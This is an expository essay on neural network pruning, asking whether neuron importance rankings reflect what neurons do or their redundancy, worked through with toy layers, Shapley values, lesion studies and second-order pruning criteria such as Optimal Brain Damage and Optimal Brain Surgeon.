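# Do neuron importance rankings used in pruning reflect function or redundancy?

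## Pruning, neuron rankings and the disputed observation

Pruning is the removal of parts of a trained neural network, usually to make the network smaller or faster. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) trace the practice back more than 35 years in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* The usual method, which has changed little in that time, is to score each part of the network for importance and remove the parts with the lowest scores. The scores also produce a ranking, which is easily read as showing which neurons the network relies on and which it doesn't use. One way to check this reading is to remove the highest-ranked neurons first and see whether performance falls. In some networks it doesn't, at least at first. Other neurons may duplicate the removed ones, or the score may have ranked the wrong neurons highest. Performance could stay level in either case, so this result alone doesn't show which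 explanation is right.

### Neurons, weights and layers

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each one by a number of its own, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. In symbols, neuron $j$ has the output

$$t_j = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_p w_{pj}\, t_p\Big),$$

where the $t_p$ are the outputs of the previous layer, $b_j$ is the constant (the bias) and $\sigma$ is the fixed function (the activation function). A common choice for $\sigma$, called ReLU, returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Each $w_{pj}$ is a weight: the strength of one connection, from neuron $p$ to neuron $j$. Training consists of adjusting the weights and biases until the network does well on a set of examples.

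A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Its last layer has one neuron per class, and it picks the class whose neuron has the highest output. Its accuracy is the share of test examples it classifies correctly, using examples that were not part of its training.

*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) includes a network trained to read handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 100 neurons each, and ten output neurons, for a total of 200 hidden neurons and 89,400 weights. Removing one neuron from the first hidden layer also removes 884 weights, 784 incoming and 100 outgoing.

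Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which are made up of filters. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the image and produces a map of where its pattern occurs. In pruning, a filter counts as a neuron because a method can score it and remove it as a whole.

### What pruning does, and how ablation differs

*Formal Algorithms for Model Efficiency* (2025) describes the generic pruning procedure in four steps: compute the scores, find the chosen fraction of parts that score lowest, remove or mask them, and optionally train what is left a little more. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) used about the simplest score available, the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights. They deleted the lowest-scoring filters in a layer, along with the maps those filters produced and the parts of the next layer that read the maps.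 They then copied the rest into a new, narrower network and retrained it for a quarter of the original training time. On VGG-16, an image classifier, trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small pictures in ten classes, this removed 64% of the parameters and 34% of the arithmetic. The error rate went from 6.75% to 6.60%.

Other methods remove single weights and leave the neurons in place. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) describes the trade-off between the two approaches. Removing single weights can greatly reduce the parameter count, but the remaining weights are scattered through the matrices, and ordinary hardware gains little speed from scattered zeros. Removing whole neurons leaves smaller, regular matrices that run faster on any machine, but it is harder to remove as large a share of the parameters this way. The speedup also depends on which layers lose parameters. Li and colleagues note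 that the fully connected layers of the standard VGG-16 hold 90% of its parameters but account for less than 1% of its arithmetic, so a method can remove most of the network's parameters and barely speed it up.

Removing a single weight and removing a whole neuron also measure different kinds of importance. Setting one weight to zero cuts one connection, but the neuron it feeds keeps working with its other connections. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) define "neuron" as an individual weight, so a reader who skips the definition will mistake their results for findings about whole neurons.

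Ablation is mechanically close to pruning but has a different aim. The experimenter replaces a neuron's output with zero, or with some other fixed or substitute value, to learn what the neuron contributes, whereas an engineer who prunes only needs the smaller network to work. Ablating one neuron at a time often reveals very little, since most single neurons have little effect on accuracy, according to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018). Amjad and colleagues attribute this to the surplus of neurons in most practical networks, so they ablated cumulatively, adding one neuron after another to the set they had already silenced.

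### Three orders of removal

Neurons can be removed cumulatively in different orders. Top-first removal starts with the highest-scored neuron and works down the ranking. Bottom-first removal, the order used in pruning, starts with the lowest-scored neuron and works up. Random removal does not use the ranking.

When accuracy is plotted against the fraction of a layer removed, each removal order gives a curve that starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance once the whole layer is gone. With a good ranking, the bottom-first curve stays flat until late, the top-first curve drops early and steeply, and the random curve runs between them. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), a study of neurons in language networks, tests its rankings this way by silencing neurons from the top and from the bottom and comparing the losses in accuracy. The random curve is the control.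 If a layer can lose half its neurons at random without harm, a bottom-first curve that stays flat up to the halfway mark is not evidence that the ranking is good.

A recent small-scale experiment shows all three orders. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. They ranked the 256 neurons of the first hidden layer by the size of their outgoing weights and removed them without retraining. Their standard training method produced concentrated networks, in which about 84 of the 256 neurons had almost no outgoing weight. A modified method, which evens out the size of the learning signal across neurons, spread the computation over nearly the whole layer. Both kinds of network use the same algorithm, and their test accuracies are close, at 99.8% and 97.6%.

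For random and top-first removal, the table gives the normalised area under the accuracy curve as the first 80% of neurons are removed. A higher number means accuracy held up better.

| Order of removal | Concentrated network | Distributed network |
|---|---|---|
| Random (area under curve) | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Top-first (area under curve) | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Bottom-first (share removed before accuracy falls below 90%) | 62% | 20% |

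Removing the top-ranked neurons first does more harm than removing neurons at random in both kinds of network, as it should if the ranking is useful. But the size of the gap differs a lot between them, even though the task and the algorithm are the same in both columns. How well a network withstands the loss of its top-ranked neurons therefore depends partly on how training happened to distribute the computation across neurons.

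### The observation and the two explanations

The disputed observation is that when neurons are removed one by one, starting with the highest-scored, accuracy stays close to its original level before it drops. Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues (2022) reported such a delay for a classifier of Mars rover images in *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations*. Their explanation, one of two readings, was that the network was robust, not that the top neurons were insignificant.

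On the redundancy explanation, the top neurons do what their scores suggest, but other neurons can supply the same usable information or effect. Accuracy therefore holds until the duplicates are removed too. Amjad and colleagues provide some evidence for this, observing that removing several neurons together often reduces performance by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. Duplicates would produce this pattern because, if two neurons carry the same signal and either is enough, performance drops only when both are removed.

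On the faulty-score explanation, the top neurons never mattered much. The score measured something else, such as the size of a neuron's weights or how often it is active, and the neurons on which accuracy depends sit further down the list. There is evidence that scores can fail like this, though the clearest cases concern single weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, took four methods that choose weights to remove before training begins and turned each one upside down, so that it discarded the weights it rated most important and kept the rest. After training, accuracy was lower for three of the methods. For the fourth, GraSP, which is meant to keep the weights that help the training signal flow, it made no difference, and Frankle and colleagues concluded that the premise of the method was in doubt. Chen and colleagues compared the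 largest tenth of a trained network's weights with the tenth whose individual removal hurt accuracy most. The two sets shared about a quarter of their members at best, where chance alone would give a tenth. (They add a warning about their own yardstick: in a large network, removing a single weight changes accuracy by little more than noise.)

Both explanations can hold at once in the same layer, but they call for different remedies. If the top of the ranking is full of duplicates, a method that keeps the highest-scored neurons wastes space, because duplicates score alike and it keeps them all. The remedy is to choose neurons as a set, taking into account what the others already contribute. If the score is faulty, choosing sets by that score will not help, and the remedy is a better score, or no score where random choice does as well.

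The difference matters more to anyone who uses a ranking to identify what neurons do. Suppose a researcher ranks neurons by their contribution to one class, then monitors the top few to tell when the network is detecting that class, or switches them off to stop it from doing so. If the neurons are redundant, monitoring may work while switching them off fails, because their duplicates still detect the class. If the score is faulty, both uses fail because the top-ranked neurons are the wrong ones.

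### Where accuracy collapses at once

In many networks, accuracy shows little or no plateau during pruning. When Li and colleagues removed the largest filters of VGG-16 first, accuracy dropped quickly, which they took to mean that the large filters were important.

Silencing neurons can do more damage in language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ranked neurons by how much their outputs changed when noise was added to the input, then silenced them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. Across 21 models, silencing a handful was often enough to destroy the ability to produce language. It took three neurons in Gemma-7B and seven in Llama-3.3-70B. In Gemma-7B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 10 to more than $10^{21}$.

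The point of collapse can vary widely even between models of similar size. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, LLaVA broke down at the fifth masking step and InstructBLIP at the 1,200th. Chen and colleagues found similar fragility among weights. When they removed the largest 10% of the weights in two ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, and twenty further rounds of training did not restore it. Most of that damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. Any explanation of the level stretch therefore also has to allow for its absence in many networks.

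### Other reasons for a level curve

Another possible explanation, besides redundancy and a faulty score, is that accuracy is a coarse measure. It depends only on which class comes first. A network usually has some output margin, the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up, and removing neurons can shrink this margin for some time before any answer changes. Qin and colleagues give an example from a 70-billion-parameter model asked for the capital of France. With the top-ranked neuron silenced, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74. With two silenced, the probability was 0.46, and "Paris" still ranked first. With three, it was 0.000005, and 30,697 other candidates ranked higher. Silencing the second neuron cut the probability by more than a third, so that neuron mattered and nothing had fully replaced it, but a measure of accuracy alone would have shown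 no harm.

How neurons are removed also matters. Amjad and colleagues set silenced neurons to zero, but found a few cases in which setting them to their average output instead made the network slightly more robust. Which neurons are ranked together can also change how useful a score appears. Two of their scores looked like poor guides to performance when they ranked the neurons of all layers together, but useful ones when they ranked each layer of a ReLU network separately.

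Compensation, also called self-repair, occurs when the remaining components change their effect after a neuron is removed, without any retraining, and offset part of the loss. It differs from redundancy, which requires that the same information or effect was already available elsewhere in the intact network. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* attributes the final collapse to errors that build up beyond the network's capacity to correct itself. This explanation involves something like compensation, but it is an interpretation of the collapse, not a measurement of self-correction.

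Retraining is the easiest of these to overlook or rule out. Good accuracy after retraining may show only that the surviving neurons could learn the task. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, randomly removed between 25% and 50% of the filters in image networks, retrained the networks, and matched the best pruning methods of the day. Feng and colleagues, who trained some 37,000 models, found that on modern networks the loss immediately after pruning is barely correlated with performance after retraining. A flat accuracy curve after retraining is therefore weak evidence about what the removed neurons did in the original network.

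## What "important" can mean when neurons duplicate one another

A layer of three neurons is small enough to work out every removal by hand, and it can already produce the disputed observation. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes and is right 50% of the time when the layer is empty, which is the level of guessing. Feature f adds 30 points of accuracy. Either of two neurons can supply it: A, or its exact copy A′. Having both adds nothing to having one. Feature g adds 10 points and depends on a single neuron, B. For any set $S$ of neurons still in place, accuracy is

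$$v(S) = 50 + 30\,[A \in S \text{ or } A' \in S] + 10\,[B \in S],$$

where a bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The full layer scores 90%. (In a real network the loss of one copy would also weaken the signal to the next layer. The example assumes that the remaining signal is strong enough to give the same answers.)

There are at least three reasonable ways to measure a neuron's importance. Its standalone value is the accuracy it adds to an empty layer. Its single-removal damage is the accuracy the full layer loses without it. Its Shapley value, explained below, averages the accuracy it adds over all the situations from an empty layer to a full one.

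| Neuron | Standalone value | Single-removal damage | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| A′ | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A is three times as important as B by standalone value, but only B has any importance by single-removal damage. Both columns are correct. Standalone value measures what a neuron can do by itself, while single-removal damage measures what the layer cannot do without it. They differ here because of duplication among the neurons.

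### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's reward among its members. To apply it here, start with an empty layer and add the neurons one at a time, crediting each with the accuracy gained at the moment it joins. The credit depends on who joined earlier, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. For a layer of $n$ neurons,

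$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(P_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(R)\big)\Big],$$

where $R$ runs over the $n!$ orders and $P_i(R)$ is the set of neurons that join before neuron $i$. Three neurons have six orders.

| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to A′ | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′, B | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| A, B, A′ | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, A′ | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| A′, A, B | 0 | 30 | 10 |
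| A′, B, A | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| B, A′, A | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 10 |

The averages add up to 40, the whole gap between the empty layer and the full one. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) lists three further properties. A neuron that never changes performance gets zero. Two neurons that are interchangeable in every setting get equal values. If a performance measure is the sum of two others, each neuron's value under it is the sum of its values under those two. No other way of dividing the total has all four properties.

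The rule about interchangeable neurons means A and A′ must split the 30 points equally. With three copies, each would get 10 points, and with four, each would get 7.5, which is less than B gets, even though A's computation hasn't changed. A neuron can therefore have a low Shapley value because it is weak or because it is strong but has many copies.

### What the scores do to a pruned layer

Removing neurons in order of standalone value, highest first, takes out A, then A′, then B. Accuracy starts at 90%, stays there after the first removal, falls to 60% after the second and ends at 50%. This small example reproduces the disputed observation, and here the redundancy explanation is right, since A does supply the layer's most valuable feature. The Shapley ranking has the same order, so it gives the same curve.

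Pruning goes wrong in a different way, when an engineer assumes that the scores for removing single neurons can be added together. The engineer measures the damage from removing each neuron alone, finds two that score zero, deletes both in one step, and ends up at 60%. Each zero was accurate only while the other copy remained.

Rescoring the remaining neurons after each removal prevents this. Once A is gone, removing A′ would lower accuracy by 30 points, while removing B would still lower it by only 10, so B goes next and accuracy ends at 80%. Both procedures remove two neurons, but this one chooses the second using scores computed after the first is gone.

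Now suppose we can keep only two neurons. Keeping A and B preserves 90%, whereas keeping A and A′ preserves 80%. Standalone value and the Shapley value both rank A and A′ at the top, so pruning by either one leaves the worse pair. A ranking can therefore reflect function correctly and still be a poor guide to pruning. The best ranking for pruning this layer is A, B, A′, which puts two identical neurons at opposite ends of the list.

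In *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017) compared scoring neurons once with rescoring them after every removal, using networks of 100 neurons trained on handwritten digits. They tested a brute-force score, which switches off each neuron in turn and records the change in error, and two approximations to that change. When they ranked the neurons once and removed the lowest-ranked first, the error began to rise immediately with all three scores. When they recomputed the brute-force ranking after every removal, they could discard almost 60% of the neurons in a one-layer network, and up to 40% in a two-layer network, without a major loss in performance and without retraining.

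Sharma and colleagues concluded that the relevant neurons rely on the apparently irrelevant ones. The three-neuron layer suggests a simpler possibility, that many of the low-scored neurons were copies of one another and pruning from a fixed list deleted whole groups of them. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since rescoring helps in both cases, but it does show that a neuron's damage score can go out of date after a few removals. Rescoring every remaining neuron by brute force after each removal takes 100 + 99 + 98 + ... + 1 = 5,050 evaluations to empty a layer of 100 neurons.

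### Neurons that matter only together

Exclusive-or is the opposite of duplication. Suppose neurons C and D are each either on or off, and the correct class is "yes" when exactly one of them is on. If all four combinations are equally common, C is on in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so a classifier that uses only C does no better than chance. The same is true of D, but the two together determine the class in every case.

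When accuracy is the measure, C and D each have a standalone value of 0 and a single-removal damage of 50. Each has a Shapley value of 25, because whichever neuron is added second raises accuracy by the full 50 points. Any score computed from one neuron's output at a time will miss this pair, including mutual information, which measures how much knowing a neuron's output helps predict the class. Amjad and colleagues use mutual information as a score but acknowledge that such quantities can mislead badly, and they propose splitting information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts.

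A pair like this can also produce a level curve. Give the layer a third neuron, E, that reaches 60% by itself but adds nothing when C and D are present. Standalone value ranks E first. Top-first removal then gives 100, 100, 50, 50, a plateau followed by a drop, much like the curve for A, A′ and B. There the top neuron supplied the main feature and had a copy. E is a minor neuron, and the two on which everything depends are at the bottom of the list. (C and D do duplicate the little that E contributes, so even this case contains some redundancy.)

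Neurons can also depend on each other by cancelling each other's effects. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that help performance if both are present or both absent, and harm it if only one is there. Removing either one alone hurts performance, so a procedure that rescores after each step and removes the neuron whose loss does the least harm will tend to keep both, even though the layer could lose the pair without harm. Sharma and colleagues seem to have found such a group in a network of 20 neurons trained to compute the cosine function. When they pruned using one of the approximate scores, the error rose sharply after a few removals and returned to zero after the sixth. They attribute this to neurons that had been cancelling each other's influence, whose effect disappeared once the whole group was gone.

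### Two questions about the top k neurons

A top-first curve tests only the neurons that are left, not what the removed neurons could have done by themselves. Two tests on a ranking's top $k$ neurons cover both cases, one keeping only those $k$ and the other keeping only the remainder. A set is sufficient if it holds performance near the original level.

| | Remainder is sufficient | Remainder is not sufficient |
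|---|---|---|
| **Top k are sufficient** | Redundancy | Sound ranking |
| **Top k are not sufficient** | Misjudged ranking | Synergy or spread-out function |

In the layer of A, A′ and B, a set counts as sufficient if it reaches 80%. With $k = 1$ under the standalone ranking, A alone scores 80 and the remainder scores 90. Both are sufficient, which correctly indicates redundancy. A ranking that put an idle neuron first because of its large weights would be misjudged, since that neuron alone would do nothing and the rest of the layer would work without it. The exclusive-or pair belongs in the last cell because neither C nor D is useful alone. A layer of four neurons that each add 10 points independently also belongs there, because any two of them provide only half the function.

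Both tests have to use the same $k$. Almost any ranking has a sufficient top set if $k$ is 95% of the layer, and almost any ranking leaves a sufficient remainder if $k$ is 5%, so combining those two results would make nearly every network appear redundant. The answer can also change with $k$, which is a reason to report several values. In the three-neuron layer, $k = 2$ puts both A and A′ in the top set. They score 80 and B alone scores 60, so the table now indicates a sound ranking even though A and A′ still duplicate each other.

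The comparison with random sets of size $k$ is needed because A and the remainder usually differ in size. Suppose "sufficient" means the full 90%. With $k = 1$, no single neuron can pass, so A fails while the remainder passes, and the table wrongly labels the ranking as misjudged. A reaches 80%, compared with an average of 73.3% for a random single neuron, so the ranking did better than chance and A failed because of its size. The same control helps with the redundancy cell. If random sets and their remainders also pass, the layer has a general surplus and the result is not specific to the top-ranked neurons.

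But a ranking can do worse than random sets even when its scores are correct. At $k = 2$, the three possible pairs score 80%, 90% and 90%, an average of 86.7%. The standalone ranking picks the 80% pair because it correctly scores A and A′ highest and selects both. Before blaming the score, a researcher would have to check whether the top set is full of near-copies. This requires examining the neurons themselves, since a neuron can be safe to prune without being redundant, for instance because it does nothing.

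### Shapley values in an image network

Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley values for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images, so it passed on nothing about the current image but later layers still received its typical level of signal. They kept all the weights fixed because retraining for every subset of filters would have taken far too much computation. Their values therefore describe what a filter contributes to this particular trained network, compared with replacing its output with the mean.

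Accuracy fell sharply as soon as the top-ranked filters were removed. It dropped from 74% to 38% without the top 10, to 8% without the top 20, and to chance without the top 30. Removing 20 random filters made no difference, which shows that the ranking identified filters that mattered more to accuracy than a random selection.

But it covers only half of the two-by-two table. The remaining filters are not sufficient at $k = 30$, but Ghorbani and Zou don't report how the 30 filters perform alone. They would almost certainly fail, since the network stopped working in trials that removed only about 10% of its filters at random. That would put the result in the cell for synergy or spread-out function, where a few filters are necessary but need thousands of others to be useful.

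The fragility also affects how the Shapley value treats copies. Once a network has failed, adding or removing one more filter makes almost no difference, and Ghorbani and Zou save time by setting those contributions to zero. A filter in Inception-v3 therefore gets credit mainly when it is among the first tenth removed. If it has an exact copy, it gets credit only when both are in that first tenth and the copy is removed first. In a random order, the probability is about one in ten for a filter without a copy and about one in 200 for a filter with one. On this rough calculation, having one copy cuts a filter's value about twentyfold, whereas it halved a neuron's value in the three-neuron layer. The ranking strongly favours filters without a substitute, so the collapse in accuracy when they are removed is not evidence that the rest of the network contains little duplication.

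In a side experiment consistent with this, Ghorbani and Zou trained a smaller network, SqueezeNet, to classify faces by gender, with and without dropout, which switches off filters at random during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. With dropout, the Shapley values clustered closer to zero and the network withstood the loss of its top filters better. They presume that dropout had encouraged redundancy, but they didn't measure it. Even with dropout, losing the top 30 filters wiped out the network's performance.

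An exact calculation would require evaluating every subset of the 17,216 filters. Ghorbani and Zou instead sampled random orderings of the filters, stopped each one when accuracy fell below a threshold, and took further samples only for filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. This took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

### Lesions in several places at once

Neuroscientists had encountered the same problem with lesions, their term for damage or ablation in a nervous system. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) argued that single lesions are inadequate even for simple neuronal systems. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. This method treats the elements of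 a nervous system as the players in Shapley's game, and performance under each combination of lesions as the reward.

The number of lesion combinations doubles with every added element, and nobody can test them all on living animals. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, use a statistical model to predict the missing results. They applied it to how a roundworm finds its way toward chemicals, using eight pairs of sensory neurons. They had data for 31 of the 256 possible combinations. The model explained 65% to 80% of the variation in held-out experiments, depending on the chemical. Kaufman and colleagues argue that the resulting Shapley values are more accurate than the individual predictions because errors average out, but this holds only if the errors aren't biased in one direction.

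The method also yields a score for pairs. Let $\gamma_{(i,j)}$ be the Shapley value of $i$ and $j$ when they are joined into one element, $\gamma_{i,\bar{j}}$ the value of $i$ when $j$ is out of action, and $\gamma_{j,\bar{i}}$ the reverse. The interaction is

$$I_{i,j} = \gamma_{(i,j)} - \gamma_{i,\bar{j}} - \gamma_{j,\bar{i}}.$$

The interaction is 30 − 30 − 30 = −30 for A and A′, 50 − 0 − 0 = +50 for C and D (without E), and 25 − 15 − 10 = 0 for A and B. A negative value indicates that the two neurons overlap, and a positive value indicates synergy. An idle neuron scores zero with every partner, so the interaction can distinguish a useless neuron from a duplicated one, which single-removal damage cannot.

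Neurons can have a negative interaction without being duplicates. In the worm, two neuron pairs, ASE and ASH, had a negative interaction for three of the four chemicals. Kaufman and colleagues did not take them for duplicates, because ASE drives the animal toward the chemical and ASH works against this. Each pair therefore lowers the other's contribution.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found that removing only the neuron with the highest Shapley value did little harm. Their 19-neuron network plays the arcade game Space Invaders and averages 337 points, against 148 for random play. That neuron, number 0, is the output for "no action". Cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut, but removing the whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections including that one, had little effect.

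They traced the reason to inhibition. One input neuron pushes the "no action" output upward, and the self-connection suppresses it. Removing the self-connection alone lets that output dominate and the player freezes, but play returns to normal if the input is removed too. The two connections had the strongest positive interaction in the network, although, unlike C and D, they carry no joint information. The self-connection is needed only to counter the input. Removing the top-ranked neuron first would therefore leave the score nearly level here, even though no duplicate replaces it.

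Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave a biased ranking and the Shapley value a more accurate one. Their account of the mechanism supports this for the connections, but it is less clear that single removal was wrong about neuron 0 as a whole, since the network plays about as well without it. The two methods differ in what else is missing when the neuron is removed. Fakhar and Hilgetag kept the weights fixed, so their figures leave out any adjustment that a brain, or a network in training, might make after damage.

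This kind of analysis requires so much computation that it was long confined to small systems. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) extended it to networks of up to 100 elements that control simulated agents. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) have since applied it to Mixtral-8×7B, a language model with tens of billions of parameters, computing each unit's separate contribution to every part of the output. Pruning methods usually have to score every neuron quickly, so most use measures that require much less computation.

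## How pruning criteria score a neuron

Most pruning criteria estimate a neuron's importance from the weights, the neurons' outputs during an ordinary forward pass, or the gradients that training already computes. Each estimate depends on an assumption about the other neurons, and that assumption determines the scores of neurons that duplicate each other.

### Size of the weights

The cheapest scores use the weights alone. For a filter with weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$, the two common versions are the $\ell_1$ norm and the $\ell_2$ norm,

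$$\|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i|, \qquad \|w\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Some criteria score a neuron by the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm of its weights, which requires no data and only one pass over the parameters. Li, Kadav and colleagues used the $\ell_1$ norm to prune VGG-16. Pruning by either norm assumes that small weights produce weak outputs, and that weak outputs matter little to later layers.

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but makes the norm of the neuron's incoming weights ten times larger. The norm therefore estimates neither the neuron's standalone value nor the damage from removing it alone, though it may correlate with both in a network where outgoing weights are of similar size.

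Many image networks follow each filter with batch normalisation, which rescales the filter's output to a standard spread, multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift. The rescaling cancels any overall change in the size of the filter's weights. Some methods score the filter by $|\gamma|$ instead, but this has a similar problem, because the next layer's weights can make up for a small $\gamma$.

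### First-order scores

A gradient is the rate at which the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, changes as a weight changes. If that rate is $g$ for a weight $w$, setting the weight to zero changes the loss $E$ by roughly $-gw$. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, define a weight's importance as the squared change in loss and approximate it this way:

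$$\big(E - E_{w=0}\big)^2 \approx (g\,w)^2.$$

They square the change because removing a weight can also lower the loss, and they count a change in either direction as importance.

For a whole neuron, imagine multiplying its output $t$ by a gate $z$ that equals 1 in the intact network. Removing the neuron means setting $z$ to 0, so the score is

$$\Big(\frac{\partial E}{\partial z}\Big)^2 = \Big(t\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial t}\Big)^2 = \Big(\sum_s g_s w_s\Big)^2,$$

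where the sum runs over the neuron's incoming weights and its bias. For a ReLU neuron, gradient times activation and gradient times weight therefore give the same number. Molchanov and colleagues compute the score on small batches of examples and then average the squares. The order matters, because the gradient averaged over the whole training set approaches zero as training converges. The extra cost is small, since training needs the gradients anyway.

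This estimates the damage from removing a single neuron, so it can also give a low score to a neuron that has a spare copy. Suppose a class score equals $\min(1,\ t_A + t_{A'})$, and both neurons output 1 for some image. Either neuron alone is enough to keep the class score at 1. Slightly decreasing one neuron's output doesn't change the class score, so both gradients are zero and both neurons get an importance score of zero, even though removing both would lower the class score from 1 to 0.

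Molchanov and colleagues state that their method treats parameters as independent. To limit the harm from this assumption, they remove about 2% of the filters at a time, rescore the rest, and advise basing the number removed per step on how correlated the neurons are. On ResNet-101, removing 10,000 neurons at once and then retraining gave an error of 25.3%, compared with 24.62% for gradual removal. They also tried every combination of removals in the 16-filter first layer of LeNet, a small image classifier. For small numbers of removals, the best combination was not much better than repeatedly removing the least harmful filter and rescoring the rest. Rescoring seems to account for most of the overlap there, though a layer of 16 filters can contain less overlap than a layer of 512.

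### Second-order scores and the missing pairs

A more accurate estimate also uses second derivatives. If each weight $w_i$ changes by $\delta_i$, the loss changes by

$$\delta E \approx \sum_i g_i\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\delta_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j .$$

The numbers $h_{ij}$ form the Hessian matrix. Each diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss along one weight. Each off-diagonal entry $h_{ij}$ measures how changing weight $j$ alters the effect of changing weight $i$, so these entries reflect duplication.

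Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, drop the first sum because the gradient is zero once training has reached a minimum. They also drop the pairwise sum. This leaves a score of

$$s_i = \frac{1}{2} h_{ii} w_i^2$$

for each weight. Their reason was computational: for a network of about 2,600 parameters the full Hessian has some 6.5 million entries, whereas the diagonal costs about as much as a gradient. They acknowledge the price, which is to assume that the loss from deleting several weights equals the sum of the losses from deleting each one.

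An example with two weights shows what is lost. Suppose neurons A and A′ always have the same output and feed the same neuron in the next layer through weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, so only the sum of the weights affects that neuron. Let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, and suppose training ends at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. All four entries of the Hessian equal 1.

Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a score of 0.5, which is exactly the loss from deleting one of them. For deleting both, it predicts a loss of 1, but the true loss is 2 because the scores omit the pairwise term, which adds another 1. The scores can also overestimate the loss. If training had ended at $w_1 = 5$ and $w_2 = -3$, the scores would be 12.5 and 4.5, for a predicted loss of 17, but the true loss from deleting both would still be 2. These two weights mostly cancel each other, yet both get high diagonal scores.

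In Le Cun and colleagues' test on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the predicted loss matched the actual loss for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that, the actual loss rose above the prediction. They attribute the gap to the neglected pairwise terms, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to the higher-order terms, which matter more once larger weights are deleted.

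### How Optimal Brain Surgeon adjusts the remaining weights

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, keep the whole Hessian $H$ and change the question. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, calculates how much the loss would rise if one weight went to zero and all the others moved to compensate as well as they could. For weight $q$ the answer is

$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}, \qquad \delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q ,$$

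where $L_q$ is the score, $\delta w$ is the change to make to all the weights, and $e_q$ is a vector with 1 in position $q$ and 0 elsewhere. After each deletion the method updates the weights and recomputes the scores.

In the two-weight example, $H$ has no inverse because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. Hassibi and Stork avoid this problem by adding a very small constant to the diagonal. The score of $w_1$ is then almost exactly 0, and the adjustment raises $w_2$ from 1 to 2, so the remaining copy carries the whole signal. On the next round, $w_2$ scores 2. These scores are correct for a duplicated pair, because removing one copy barely changes the loss once the other is adjusted, while removing the second copy as well raises it.

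The adjustment also distinguishes an idle weight from a replaceable one, since removing an idle weight requires no change to the others. The method estimates the damage that remains after the other weights are adjusted, so it is a poor guide to the damage from removing one weight while the others stay fixed.

Hassibi and Stork show that the simpler scores are special cases of their formula. If the Hessian is diagonal, the formula reduces to Optimal Brain Damage. If all the diagonal entries are also equal, it ranks weights by size alone. Every Hessian they examined was far from diagonal. In a nine-weight network trained on exclusive-or, the three methods each chose a different weight to delete first. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve the problem, and further training did not fix the other two. On three small benchmark tasks, networks pruned by Optimal Brain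 Surgeon to 14, 15 and 4 weights matched the accuracy of trained networks with 58, 39 and 39.

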